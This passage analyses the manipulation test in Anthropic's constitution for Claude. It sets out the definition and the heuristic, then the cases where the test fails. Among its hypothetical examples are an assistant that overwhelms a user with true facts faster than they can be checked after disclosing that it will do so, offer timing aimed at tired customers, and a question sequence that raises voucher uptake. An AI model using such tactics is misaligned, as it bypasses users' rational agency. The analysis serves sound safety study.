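Written principles can cover techniques nobody has foreseen, as long as a model can apply them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which Fortune reported on as a new document in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026), sets out the values the company wants Claude models to have. Anthropic generally prefers developing judgment to imposing strict rules, partly because rules often fail to anticipate every situation. It also thinks training on a narrow rule can have broad effects. For example, a model taught always to recommend professional help, even when this isn't in the person's interest, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping.

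The document defines manipulation as an attempt to influence someone's beliefs or actions through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. Legitimate means include evidence, demonstrations, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. For harder cases, it adds the heuristic that Claude should treat it as a "red flag for manipulation" if Claude is trying to influence someone in ways it "wouldn't feel comfortable sharing" or that it expects the person would be upset to learn about.

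Neither part of the test refers to a particular tactic, so the test can apply to a technique that no annotator has seen. If a model can detect that it is timing an offer for when a customer is most tired, it could predict that the customer would object. The test can also give false alarms. Someone planning a surprise party wouldn't want to reveal the plan, although the guest will probably be delighted to learn of it later.

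The test is less useful against overpowering persuasion that an assistant discloses. Suppose the assistant tells a user that it will argue for the power station, that it will present dozens of true facts faster than anyone can check them, and that this method changes many people's minds. The user agrees to continue and ends up in favour. The assistant has nothing left to disclose, and the user may not be upset, so the conversation can pass both parts of the test. But the disclosure did not help the user check the facts. Smith and colleagues also cite earlier research in which disclosure left people's behaviour unchanged, or even made them feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

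Other parts of the constitution may cover this case. If the speed of the argument keeps the user from reflecting, it could count as bypassing their rational agency. Anthropic also wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and to be wary of promoting its own views, because Claude talks to so many people that it could have an outsized effect on society. A company that uses Claude may turn off the balanced perspectives, though, for purposes such as debate practice. Anthropic acknowledges that the line between manipulation and respectful influence can be complicated, and expects the question to matter more as AI systems gain stronger advantages over people in knowledge and reasoning. The heuristic is only a warning sign, so passing it doesn't show that the influence is acceptable.

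The test also depends on the model representing what it is doing. If the airline's assistant doesn't represent why its questions work, it has nothing uncomfortable to share. The test would also miss a slant that a news assistant absorbed from its training text, because that assistant isn't trying to influence anyone.

Developers could apply the second part themselves. They might tell customers that people who get these questions take the voucher two and a half times as often as people who don't, and that nobody knows why. If most customers were upset, the developers would have a reason to remove the sequence, even without knowing how it works. They would first have to notice the difference in sales and be willing to disclose it.
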